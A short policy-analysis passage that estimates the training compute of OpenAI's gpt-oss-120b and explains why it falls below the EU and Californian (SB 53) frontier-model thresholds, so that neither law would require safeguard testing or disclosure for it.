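OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b falls well below both thresholds. OpenAI reported that training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At the rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold for systemic risk and about 3% of the Californian one. OpenAI is a large company that trains frontier models, but SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, not for every model such a company releases. If OpenAI published gpt-oss under the same Apache licence today, neither law would normally require it to test what the model could do without its safeguards or to disclose the results.
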